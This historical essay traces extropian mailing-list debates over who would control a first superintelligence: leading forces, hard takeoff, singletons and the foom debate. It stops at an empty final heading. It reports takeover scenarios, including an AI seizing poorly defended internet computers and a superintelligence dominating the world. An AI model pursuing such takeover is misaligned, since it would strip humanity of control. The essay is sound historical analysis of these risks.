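# Who should control the first superintelligence: the early debates among extropians and transhumanists

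## The people, the mailing lists and their shared ideas

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. In the 1990s much of the debate about it took place on an email list run by the Extropy Institute, a small Californian non-profit, for people interested in the far future. Many subscribers expected machines more intelligent than any human within their own lifetimes. Between about 1996 and 2006, some of them argued on this list and a smaller one called SL4 about what would happen if one machine, person or team gained overwhelming power before everyone else. They disagreed over whether such a winner was likely, how to make it benevolent, who should direct it, and whether even a well-meaning person deserved to do so.

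### The Extropy Institute and its people

Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, and the lawyer Tom W. Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The first issue ran to fifty copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait by an AI researcher who knew some of the group. The two men then founded the Extropy Institute. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* and *The Subculture*, a chapter of the recent history *The Genesis Book*, both date this to 1990, when the community had at most a couple of hundred people; other accounts give 1992. The extropians' email list began in 1991. "Extropy" was a made-up opposite of entropy, and *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for growth. The institute promoted life extension,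 intelligence enhancement, space settlement and artificial intelligence, along with a dislike of centralised government. Goertzel judged that the vast majority of extropians were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all of the state.

More was the institute's president and wrote its principles. The Observer (1995) reported that he was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American firm that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. It also put Robin Hanson, later an economist, first among the group's thinkers, citing his proposal for a betting market in ideas and his theories about copying minds into computers. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to win the subject some academic respect. Anders Sandberg, also Swedish, was a neuroscience student and a regular on the list.

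Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979 and largely self-taught, thought it best to build a computer smarter than people and let it work out the remaining problems. Eugen Leitl, a chemist by training who posted from Germany, and Samantha Atkins, a software engineer, both came to question his plans. An earlier and more hostile opponent wrote under the name den Otter. In the thread *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, den Otter (1999) wrote that a rational person would hold off the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself". By January 2000, in a thread from the *transhuman-digest* list, den Otter put the chance that superintelligent machines would kill everyone at much more than 50%, but argued from 50% because that figure was less controversial.

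### A shared vocabulary

The debaters took some of their terms from science fiction, including "the Singularity", the expected point at which intelligence greater than human begins to drive change. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, described it loosely as a time when everything is so different and changing so fast that nobody can foresee life beyond it. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, preferred the more specific version of Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, who argued that forecasters fail at that point because they are trying to predict minds better than their own. An engineer can predict the next decade's aircraft from the last decade's only if people of roughly the same ability keep designing them.

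A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. It would out-argue the best lawyer and out-plan the best general, whereas a chess computer beats the world champion only at chess. Subscribers to the lists often spoke instead of a "Power", Vinge's word for a being vastly beyond human ability, whether it began as a human or a machine. The word mattered because some subscribers hoped to become Powers themselves. Yudkowsky (2000), in the same *transhuman-digest* thread, told den Otter that their only difference was that den Otter believed he would be better off if he became a Power first.

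The usual route to superintelligence for a person was uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. If the computer ran a thousand times faster than a brain, the upload would live through a year in less than nine hours, and it could alter its own mind. The route for a machine was seed AI. As Goertzel explained Yudkowsky's idea, programmers first write a moderately intelligent program that can modify its own code. If the program finds a change that makes it a slightly better programmer, the improved version then finds changes that the first one missed, and the process repeats until the result is superintelligent.

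In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular nanotechnology, which would use machines to build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If every machine made one copy an hour, a single machine would grow to more than a billion in thirty hours. The same machines could repair a body or make weapons.

### Spontaneous order and the single winner

Extropians found it awkward to forecast a world in which one party wins everything. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) had asked transhumanists to accept spontaneous order as a constraint on their goals. A spontaneous order is a pattern that nobody designed, such as a language or a market. More argued, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, that a central planner cannot collect much of what producers know because they cannot put it into words, and that whatever the planner does collect is out of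 date by the time it arrives. Prices avoid this problem by passing the relevant information to the people who need it, without anyone having to understand the whole. More added that greater computing power would not solve the planner's problem.

By 1996 spontaneous order was one of five official extropian principles. In that year's version of the principles, More looked forward to a "polycentric system of distributed power", rejected central control by experts and promised that extropians would seek "neither to rule others nor to be ruled". Yet self-copying machines and self-improving programs both seemed to favour whoever started first. Bostrom later called the possible end state a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

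Members of the list came close to this problem in August 1996 while discussing governments. Hal Finney (1996), in the thread *The Extropian Principles*, remarked that in some sense everything that happens is spontaneous, so governments could count as spontaneous orders too. A few days later More conceded that spontaneous processes can produce results "inimical to spontaneous order", and wanted to restrict the term to exclude such results. Sarah Marr asked whether he was then defining spontaneous order by what extropians happened to find desirable, an objection that More (1996) quoted in his next reply in the same thread. More was talking about states, but his concession applies equally to a technological race, since free competition among many developers could end with one of them in charge of the rest.

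More dropped the principle two years later, for other reasons. While revising the text in October 1998, he explained in the thread *Extropian Principles 3.0: Please comment on new version draft* that he no longer wanted to treat markets as fundamental. The discussion had been about work and living off investments. On 21 October, *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998) announced the replacement, "Open Society". The new text, *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998), opposed "dangerous concentrations of coercive power" and warned that such power corrupts. This is a better objection to a single winner than the old one, because it holds even if the winner plans well.

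Hayek's argument shows that a central planner will run an economy badly, but not that nobody can seize one, and a ruler with self-copying machines might tolerate the inefficiency. The argument may also fail for a mind much larger than the minds it governs. Max More had said in 1991 that designed orders can be no more complex than their designers can grasp, but a superintelligence could grasp more than human designers can. In 1998 he wrote that no experts could control a society made up of "other individuals like themselves", but a superintelligence would not be like the individuals under it. It is unclear whether More had that case in mind. If many superintelligences arose together, their society would be as hard to plan as the human one, and Hayek's argument would apply again. Whether it applied therefore depended largely on whether one superintelligence would arise before the others.

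Max More condemned the faith that some external force, "whether God, State, or extraterrestrials", would solve human problems. A plan to build one benevolent machine and leave the rest to it looked rather like that faith, although its supporters could answer that they intended to build the machine themselves.

### The Singularity Institute and the Singularitarian Principles

By 1999 Yudkowsky wanted an organisation of his own. On 1 September he asked the list, in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, Drexler's nanotechnology group, had found their first funders and become non-profits. He added that readers could guess why he was asking. He also ran an email list for "Singularitarians". According to Goertzel, discussions there led to the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to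 create a seed AI.

By 2001 Yudkowsky was running the SL4 mailing list too. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how much future technology a person can contemplate without alarm. The scale runs from people who are comfortable with present-day technology to people who can discuss Powers and the Singularity calmly. Members could therefore skip the beginners' arguments. But the list also drew people who already took the Singularity seriously, so agreement on SL4 is weak evidence that an idea would have persuaded anyone else.

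Some of the movement's heroes seemed to think that people trying to bring about the Singularity owed nothing to everyone else. Goertzel cites a 1993 exchange in which the roboticist Hans Moravec called the social effects of his robots largely irrelevant, since people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Yudkowsky took a different view in the Singularitarian Principles, which he wrote and revised between 1999 and April 2001. He defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and works to that end.

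Three of the principles bear on control. One of them, "Globalism", requires activists to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity. They may want to become gods, provided they believe godhood is open to everybody. They may also believe that the first group to build an AI will control the universe, provided they would be content for a fellow Singularitarian to build it. Yudkowsky explicitly excluded anyone who expects the first upload to win everything and wants to be that upload, a description that closely fits den Otter. He compared such a person to someone who wants liberty only for himself and is therefore not a libertarian.

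In "Solidarity", Yudkowsky argued for building a superintelligence quickly. He argued that someone will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that only a superintelligence can have a conscience. In his view, delay would condemn people now living to die of old age, and the coercion needed to enforce it would drive the work into secret programmes, probably run by rogue states or terrorists.

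"Nonsuppression" forbade activists to block one another's technologies. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead to a short planetary war but still opposed banning its development, though he favoured limits on the spread of dangerous technologies once they existed. He opposed bans partly for tactical reasons. For every transhumanist who feared technology A and loved B, he argued, there was probably another with the opposite view, and if they sabotaged each other, less thoughtful people would develop the technologies first. A law against nanotechnology would also make a law against AI easier to pass. His ethical reason was that humans, with their evolved emotions, cannot trust themselves to steer the future without safeguards, and he did not presume to know better than the developers he feared. The principle did not protect projects that deliberately attacked others.

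These obligations required an activist to share everyone's fate, but not to ask anyone's permission. Yudkowsky even allowed that a superintelligence certain to exterminate humanity, its makers included, "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", and such an outcome would satisfy Globalism. He asked so little of the winner partly because he was confident that forces on this scale would treat all human beings alike, whoever had set them going. Anyone who doubted that had reason to ask more of the winner.

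### The archives and their gaps

Most of what the extropians wrote before the middle of 1996 is missing. In the thread *Is there an archive for the extropians?*, More (1996) told Leitl that no archive existed for the list's first five years. Tim Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained that the old list was private and nobody could forward a post without its author's permission, so anything of value on it was "essentially lost". Hanson (1996), in *Old Extropians Archives*, proposed that one volunteer gather members' private copies and delete the words of anyone who had not consented. A few scraps survive because someone passed them on. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* (1994), a weekly report that a subscriber forwarded to a cryptography list, counts 24 messages from 21 people.

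The public archive begins in July 1996 and is far larger. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes a searchable interface to about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Its maker later added the successor list, bringing the total to 256,000 messages over twenty years. One commenter there noted a gap of about a year and a half between the end of one widely used copy of the old archive and the start of the new one. Some dates are also unreliable. The index for August 2000, headed *Extropians*, lists messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders' clocks were wrong. SL4's messages survive in a separate public archive.

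Judging by the same index, the control question was probably a small part of the list's discussion. Of the 1,633 messages it covers, only a handful have subject lines that mention AI, uploading or the Singularity, though a thread could wander from its title. Other subjects include telomeres, patents, genetically modified wheat and the Burning Man festival. Two thousand authors wrote 130,000 messages, an average of 65 each, but a few people wrote far more. Dossy (2002), in the thread *META: List Overposting*, quotes Lee Daniel Crocker defending a cap on posts per person because the most frequent posters tend to write fluff. Brian Atkins (2001), in the thread *META: To my fellow Extropians*, complained that apparently few actual extropians were left, and a former regular, in the thread *META: List Focus*, wrote that they had given up on the list a year or more before because of the noise.

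The most vocal debaters did not speak for the others. In March 2000, a participant in the thread *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* wrote that almost nobody on the list besides Yudkowsky believed in an absolute morality that a Power would discover, and that most members thought the idea was incoherent. The participant added that the quarrel between Yudkowsky and den Otter was not very important to an outsider.

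## Why they expected a single first mover

In nearly every later dispute on the lists, participants assumed there would be a first mover, meaning a person, group or machine that gains a powerful enough technology early enough to dominate everyone else. The idea came first from nanotechnology and later from artificial intelligence.

### Drexler's leading force

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler used "leading force" to mean whoever first develops assemblers, his word for the self-copying machines of nanotechnology. He presumed that a government or a group of governments would control it. A state with one working assembler could have a vast number within days and use them to make existing weapons out of better materials. It could also have new weapons already designed, since engineers know how atoms behave and can plan what to build before they have the machines to build it. Drexler called this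 "design-ahead". He concluded that a state could turn the breakthrough into a decisive military force, if not overnight then with unprecedented speed.

In the past, he wrote, a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance. With replicators or advanced AI, a one-day lag could be fatal. If assemblers double every hour, a rival who starts a day late has one machine for every 17 million of the leader's. That ratio lasts only while the leader has the raw material and energy to keep doubling, so the leader would have to use the advantage quickly.

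Drexler considered several ways of avoiding such a race and found fault with each. A country that banned the research at home would give the lead to a more repressive one. A worldwide ban would have to separate permitted from forbidden work, which would be difficult because biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing leads to AI. Inspectors also could not find a microscopic replicator or a program the way they can count missiles. Enforcing a ban by conquest would require one power to occupy others that had nuclear weapons, and then give up its own research. He took joint development with the Soviet Union more seriously, but thought the resulting balance would be unstable because each side could gain by striking first, like two gunmen with drawn weapons.

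Drexler wanted the democracies to keep their lead and use it to build "active shields", automated defences that would attack dangerous replicators much as white blood cells attack bacteria. He expected a dangerous period before they were ready, because shields would be harder to design than weapons. During that period, the leading force could hand out assemblers that make only a fixed range of products, let researchers experiment inside sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, and destroy the records of how it built the first machines. Drexler admitted that these tactics would only delay the threat. He also expected the leading force to use its "temporary but overwhelming military advantage" to stop any opponent from catching up. The shields would then face only what attackers could gather in secret, rather than the resources of half a continent.

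By that time the leading force might have automated engineers working a million times faster than human ones. Drexler reckoned that a year of their work would amount to a million years of engineering. This estimate assumes that engineering consists entirely of thinking. If designers also have to build and test things, a faster engineer waits just as long as a slow one for the results, although tests on very small machines may be quick.

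Drexler knew that he was describing "a concentration of power greater than any in history". He relied on liberal democratic institutions to restrain it, along with AI systems that would check one another. He noted that democratic governments can already blast continents and kill their own citizens, and that people live with this because those governments are fairly tame. This is some comfort if the leading force is an alliance of established states, but much less if it is a company or a few programmers, as many of the later debaters expected.

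### Automatic police

Extropians were unlikely to welcome governments as the owners of the shields. Drexler had already hinted at an alternative, an orbiting defence that would fire only at massive flights of missiles and could not distinguish one side's missiles from the other's. It would serve its builders' interests, but no general would command it from day to day.

The extropians called a whole society run on this principle a "nanarchy". Orion's Arm, a collaborative science-fiction project whose encyclopaedia preserves some of the movement's vocabulary, defines it as automatic government and law enforcement by nanomachines or robots, without human control. The machines also prevent anyone from overthrowing them or changing their programming except through permitted channels. *Extropy* magazine ran a forum on the subject in 1994. In *Uploading*, Filiss lists the forum under Drexler's name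 as eight pages on "Automated police & defense".

A nanarchy appealed to people who wanted protection without rulers, because it has no ruler once it is running. But it needs a first mover at least as much as a world government does, since somebody has to write the rules and release the machines before anyone else releases different ones. Its builders permanently decide what it will enforce on everybody.

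Others wanted everyone to have shields. In the thread *Avoiding nuclear anarchy*, Mark Grant (1997) told Bostrom that banning a technology by force gives people a false sense of security and keeps them from adopting realistic defences. He asked which was safer, a world where nanotechnology is illegal but small groups of fanatics can develop it, or one where everybody has "numerous layers of active shields". If Drexler was right that the weapons come before the shields, Grant's preferred world would first have to survive a period with weapons and no shields, when nobody would be far enough ahead to keep order.

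In his position paper *The Abuse of Power on the Eve of the Nanotechnology Revolution*, Tihamer Toth-Fejel discussed the danger from whoever holds such weapons. He belonged to the Molecular Manufacturing Shortcut Group of the National Space Society, an American organisation that promotes space settlement. According to Foresight Institute's *Tihamer Toth-Fejel on Abuse of Power*, the group cited Lord Acton's warning that power tends to corrupt as its reason for taking precautions "so that humanity survives".

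### Getting there before the nanotechnologists

By December 1998, Yudkowsky was citing nanotechnology as his main reason for haste. A subscriber named Billy Brown had asked why anyone should build a seed AI when it was so dangerous. Yudkowsky (1998) answered in the thread *Singularity: AI Morality*, "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists." He wrote that if nuclear war did not come in 2000, "grey goo", or runaway self-copying machines that consume the living world, would destroy humanity a few years later. He thought that slowing nanotechnology down would only shift its development from Zyvex, a Texan company trying to build assemblers, to Saddam Hussein. He also thought somebody would eventually build a self-improving AI, so the important questions for safety were when it would be built and who would build it.

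Brown had proposed a weaker machine. It would write programs for people, but it would have no self-awareness, would stop after completing a single goal and would not change its own running code. Its abilities would grow more slowly, perhaps slowly enough for people to enhance their own intelligence first. Yudkowsky doubted that a machine with these limits would be useful. His example was EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program that learned which of its own rules of thumb worked best. Without the ability to watch and improve itself, he said, it "would collapse in a heap". He also expected human enhancement to be slow, because the procedures would probably have to start in infancy, so each round of experiments would take about ten years.

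Brown (1998) replied the same day that he had never found grey goo plausible. He argued that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle, and that human designers would develop one only in small steps. Until something removed that bottleneck, he wrote, "no one group will ever be that far ahead of the herd". This is a serious objection to Drexler's idea of a leading force. An assembler can copy itself in an hour, but somebody has to design it first, and a lead in copying gives a state little advantage if it has few designs worth copying. Brown also thought that humanity would fare better if many near-equals brought about the Singularity together and restrained one another.

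The argument about nanotechnology returned in September 1999, in the thread *Principle of Nonsuppression*. Grant (1999) quoted Yudkowsky as saying that once Zyvex had nanotechnology, he would favour its "immediately conquering the world" to keep it from anyone else, and complained of "control freaks". Yudkowsky (1999) replied that ordinary violence has a stable libertarian solution, in which people keep the means to fight and gang up on anyone who attacks first. With nanotechnology, the first attacker might wipe out all the others, leaving nobody to gang up. He concluded that whoever got it first had a responsibility to stop its spread "by any means necessary". He added that he really wanted AI and no nanotechnology at all.

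Grant, whose employer designed computer chips, called the idea of a takeover within days "blatantly absurd". His firm's chips had for years contained features that programmers were only just starting to use, and he expected software for nanomachines to lag in the same way. Yudkowsky partly agreed, writing that the first group to get nanotechnology would probably lack the AI and the prepared software to exploit it fully. He found this more frightening, presumably because rivals would then have time to arm. In that case he hoped for little more than a few people leaving the planet and finishing a seed AI in orbit around "the ashes of Earth".

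Yudkowsky had a reason to hurry to build a seed AI whether or not nanotechnology would produce a single winner. In his view, if nanotechnology came quickly, its first owner could rule the world, and if it came slowly, there would be a war. His argument assumed that a seed AI could be built before either happened.

### Billy Brown's conditions for a hard takeoff

A month after dismissing grey goo, Brown described something that could break the design bottleneck. It was a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to superhuman intelligence too fast for others to catch up or respond. Brown (1999), in the thread *Paths to Uploading*, did not think it inevitable or even the most likely outcome. He thought it a serious possibility only if all of the following were true:

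1. People can build a program that writes software as well as a human programmer does.
2. They do not succeed until they have hardware much faster than the human mind, which Brown expected between 2010 and 2020.
3. They succeed before the enhancement of human intelligence has gathered pace.
4. Minds far more intelligent than humans can exist.
5. Greater intelligence does not demand an extraordinary explosion in computing power. Doubling it might take two, ten or even a hundred times the speed.
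6. A slow, stupid opponent with more resources can beat a fast, clever one, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with the gap, until at some point it cannot win at all.

The argument depends heavily on the second condition. If the first such program runs on hardware that can barely support it, it will write code at about human speed and its makers can follow what it does. If hardware has advanced faster than software, the program will start out much faster than any human programmer. It also never mistypes or forgets the name of a variable. Brown thought it could compress years of programming into days, hours or even minutes.

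Its makers could still switch it off at that point, but Brown expected that the average researcher would not, and that Yudkowsky certainly would not. Next, the program would work out how to use its hardware to think better as well as faster. It would then excel at writing code and at thinking about thought, and could quickly invent any human skill for which it had the data.

The weakest step in Brown's argument is the one from faster to better, which he supported only with the size of the hardware advantage. He also left out a condition that is important to the question of control, that nobody else has a similar program at the same time. A rival one week behind has lost if the takeoff lasts hours, but if it lasts years, or if two laboratories start within the same hour, there may be no single winner even though all six conditions hold.

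Brown was responding to what he called "cogent objections" from Anders Sandberg, though he restated his own case instead of answering them one by one. Sandberg had published some of his doubts the previous year, in a commentary on Vinge's Singularity. He distinguished three meanings of "Singularity": a leap into a more-than-human condition, a point where growth starts to slow, and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. He thought the idea of a leap was the most dangerous because it made the future look all-powerful and inevitable, and so discouraged people from thinking about it. He also discussed how technology spreads, and the scientists, engineers and businessmen that faster growth requires. Brown's first condition covers only programmers, so an AI that met it would still depend on these other people unless it could replace them too.

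### Vinge's Singularity and Hanson's economy

Sandberg wrote that commentary at the invitation of Robin Hanson, who wanted people to examine one definite version of the Singularity instead of shifting between several. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people Hanson approached, among them Drexler, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the statistician I. J. Good, who had predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Thirteen sent commentaries, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

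Vinge expected the transition to be extremely fast, though he hoped for a slow one, which he said would be much safer. On the list, he ranked a very hard takeoff across many small, connected systems as the first possibility, and no Singularity at all as the second, because people would fail to manage the complexity of their software. The first scenario had no obvious winner, since a network of small machines need not belong to anybody. He also imagined two states with rival military programmes, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win for good. They would spy on each other with better and better technology until the race came down to its final hours and both took enormous chances. Vinge thought this might cause extinction, which would make the belief in a first mover dangerous even if it were false.

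Max More, in his commentary, accepted that machines would reach human-level intelligence but not that superintelligence would follow quickly. A very fast human-level mind would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower people. He thought a few such minds would make little difference, and that even millions would bring rapid improvement but no sudden jump. Cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence, he argued, and had not yet made anyone much smarter.

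Hanson's commentary dealt with the picture of an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter. To see how this could run away, suppose that the first improvement takes a week and that every later one is equally hard. The engineer, now 1% smarter, makes the next improvement in 1/1.01 weeks, the one after that in 1/1.01² weeks, and so on. The times add up to 101 weeks:

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101

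The engineer would therefore make infinitely many improvements in just under two years. If each improvement is instead 1% harder than the one before, the extra intelligence only cancels out the extra difficulty, so every step takes a week and intelligence doubles about every 70 weeks. If each improvement is 2% harder, each step takes longer than the last.

Hanson argued that difficulty does rise, because people make the easiest improvements first. Teachers start with the most valuable concepts, and further schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers improve quickly at first and then slowly. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the twentieth century, but at a steady pace. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, because the design problems had also become harder. These examples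 are reasonable grounds for doubting a runaway, but none involves a mind that rewrites itself, so they don't show how fast the difficulty would rise for such a mind.

He made a related point about the economy. Faster or cleverer thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper, but each such saving raises output once and does not permanently increase its growth rate.

On the list, Hanson argued that progress in AI had depended on "lots of little insights" that take years of reading and experience to accumulate. Yudkowsky expected a few big wins instead. John Clark, another subscriber, asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Hanson said he would first have to hear why the rate would rise.

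A few days earlier, Hal Finney had suggested that computers would supply most of the world's thinking power within a few decades, and that their share could then grow to thousands, millions and then billions of times humanity's. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice. For the sake of argument, he granted that total computing power was what mattered and that it would keep growing at the current rate even when it dominated the economy. That gave "maybe a doubling time of every two years", and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge.

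A doubling time of two years would be very fast for an economy, but too slow for a short lead to make conquest easy. A competitor six months behind the leader would still have 84% of the leader's capacity. With Drexler's machines, doubling every hour, a competitor one day behind would have almost none of it. The gap depends on the length of the lead divided by the doubling time, so people who agreed about the lead could still disagree about the outcome. But Hanson's figure is for computing as a whole. In a hard takeoff, one project doubles far faster than the rest of the world, and a worldwide growth rate cannot show whether that is possible.

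Hanson ended the exercise disappointed. He conceded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean little more than that big changes would follow the arrival of superhumans, and he complained that Vinge would not defend his views on how fast those changes would come.

### What Bostrom meant by a singleton

In his commentary for Hanson, Bostrom had mentioned in passing that he suspected there might not be many independent, competing agents after the Singularity. Two months later, in the thread *SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) tried to describe the alternative, a "singleton", though he admitted on 22 November that he was still looking for a really good definition. He wrote that a singleton need not be a single mind, since it could contain many independent minds, including human ones. The term had more to do with efficiency on a global scale. Hanson had described a future in which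 colonists burn up the resources of space in a race to settle it, and Bostrom said that such a wasteful world could not be a singleton. He left the singleton's goal open, but said it might be to let humans and posthumans pursue their own goals without coercion.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton by the powers of the single agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A wasteful world dictatorship would qualify, although Bostrom's 1998 definition seemed to exclude it.

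Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and an upload that has become superintelligent and taken over the world. A singleton could also arise without any central authority, if all advanced cultures came to hold the same values or if everyone adopted a moral code that rewarded those who followed it. A superintelligent singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life. This partly answers the extropian objection to central planning, because a singleton can leave the economy and most other things alone.

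Bostrom thought a good singleton could solve problems that no collection of independent powers could. In an arms race, every state may prefer that all of them disarm, but none can safely disarm first. A singleton could make them all disarm. It could also prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, or stop competition from driving the evolution of society in a direction nobody wants. This benefit follows almost directly from the definition, since an agency that can control everyone can also coordinate them. How well it would do this depends on its goals, which the definition does not specify.

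Bostrom acknowledged that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to check it. A bad state's neighbours may overtake it, invade it, take in its refugees or show its people a better way to live. Surveillance and mind control might also make a bad singleton permanent. He nevertheless thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. Political units had been growing since hunter-gatherer bands, and he cited Drexler for the idea that a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology would let one agency stop the others from catching up.

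A singleton is different from a first mover, since a singleton could come about by treaty, without a race, and a first mover could decline to rule. Bostrom counted protection against a first mover among the benefits of a singleton. If one existed before the decisive breakthrough, it could prevent a state, an elite or an individual from using the new technology to take everything, and might share the gains more equally. In 1998 he had argued that such possibilities were worth studying because human choices before the Singularity might determine what kind of world followed, whereas Yudkowsky thought that world could take care of itself.

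### One team against the world

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question ten years later, in late 2008, when they debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that one small team, or one machine, would get ahead of everyone else. They called this sudden rise "foom". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

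Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another and plans to keep the improvements to itself. Better tools make its toolmakers more productive, and they make still better tools, until the company's costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He said that no more than three such episodes of mutual improvement in all of human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

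Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart assembled a skilled team to build such tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if a head start on a powerful, self-reinforcing technology could win control of the world, Engelbart's team should have had a decent chance. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He had made the same argument in 1998.

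Yudkowsky thought a takeover of the world had succeeded twice before, and he asked what distinguished those cases from Engelbart's. His later comments make clear that one was the rise of the human brain; neither was farming or industry. He thought the difference was what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Engelbart's tools made his staff somewhat more productive but left them with human brains, whereas an AI that improves its own design is also improving the designer. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and did not see why AIs should have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

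Yudkowsky did accept every factor on Hanson's list of what determines how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The gap widens when past wins help a competitor win again, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and when the first to arrive can seize a resource and defend it easily. It narrows when competitors buy from one another, share technical standards or learn one another's secrets. Hanson thought that information leaks explained much of the historical record. The form of life we belong to seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but farming and industry spread far more evenly because people could copy their neighbours.

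Yudkowsky suggested several more factors. One was that an AI might be able to take over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs, which would turn a short lead in software into a lasting lead in hardware. This factor hardly applies to ordinary companies, since any number of them can use a good design at once unless patents prevent it.

Engelbart's failure is good evidence against a takeover by people with better tools. It is weaker evidence against a takeover by a machine that can do the toolmakers' work itself, because human toolmakers set the pace in Engelbart's case. One weakness of Yudkowsky's example of the human brain is that other apes could not copy it, whereas rival laboratories can copy one another's programs, hire one another's staff and buy the same computers. A single winner becomes likely if an AI's improvements speed up its work more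 than the remaining problems slow it down, and if this happens before the methods leak. If progress needs thousands of insights, along with experiments and goods from the rest of the economy, the leader has to trade with others and cannot easily keep its secrets from them.

Dominating a market is also different from controlling the world. Hanson's UberTool would take over by underselling its competitors, who would survive and could ask a government to break it up. Drexler's leading force could stop its opponents from ever catching up, and only its own government would be strong enough to restrain it. To reach that position, an AI would need a way to turn intelligence into physical force, and people on the lists usually said it would invent nanotechnology.

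## Bostrom and Yudkowsky on building values into a superintelligence, December 1998

If one machine could dominate everyone else, its goals would matter a great deal. In December 1998 Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about this on the Extropians list, first in the thread *Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?* and then in *Singularity: AI Morality*. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, wanted the builders of a superintelligence to give it values that would protect human beings. Yudkowsky, who was nineteen, thought that a superintelligence would understand right and wrong far better than its builders did, and that they should let it find its own answers.

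### Yudkowsky's case for leaving morality to the machine

Yudkowsky distrusted human wishes, including his own. On 2 December he told Paul Hughes, a subscriber who put his own survival first, that human drives were a leftover from hunter-gatherer tribes and that Hughes was embracing "a set of genetic puppet strings" (Yudkowsky, 1998). Yudkowsky believed that a goal could be correct or mistaken, much as a person can see an object or hallucinate one. He added that if no goals were correct, his were as good as anyone's.

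Two days later Yudkowsky was defending an argument with two main premises, that moral questions have real answers that do not depend on anyone's opinion and that nobody knows those answers yet. He concluded that people should create a superintelligence to find them. When Alejandro Dubrovsky objected that discovering the meaning of life might itself be bad, Yudkowsky replied that it was "unqualifiedly good" for a superintelligence to find out the truth and act on it.

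He did not claim to know that moral truth exists. If it did not, he reasoned, nobody could truly say that he was wrong to behave as though it did. Ten years later, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) described this step as a calculation of expected value. To put it in symbols, let p be the probability that moral truth exists. If it exists, building a superintelligence has the value B and not building one has the value N. If it does not exist, every outcome has the value zero. The two choices are then worth:

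building: p × B + (1 − p) × 0

not building: p × N + (1 − p) × 0

The second terms are the same, so building is the better choice whenever B is greater than N, however small p is. The problem is the value of zero assigned to both choices if there is no moral truth. Dan Fabulich, another subscriber, pointed out on 6 December that people would still have their own aims to guide them in that case. Fabulich wrote that many people already find their lives meaningful without looking for anything beyond those aims. Someone who wants to stay alive would still want to avoid extinction after learning that there is no moral truth.

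Yudkowsky told Hughes that he had never proposed to exterminate humanity himself, but that he would defer to a superintelligence even if he knew its decision would mean everyone's death. Assuming that life has a meaning, he put the chance that the Singularity was a good thing at 98% and the chance that human awareness was a good thing at 40%. But he thought that everyone had to respect the ordinary rules of social cooperation until a superintelligence existed, and he would not grossly violate them to bring about the Singularity.

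### Bostrom's plan and its dangers

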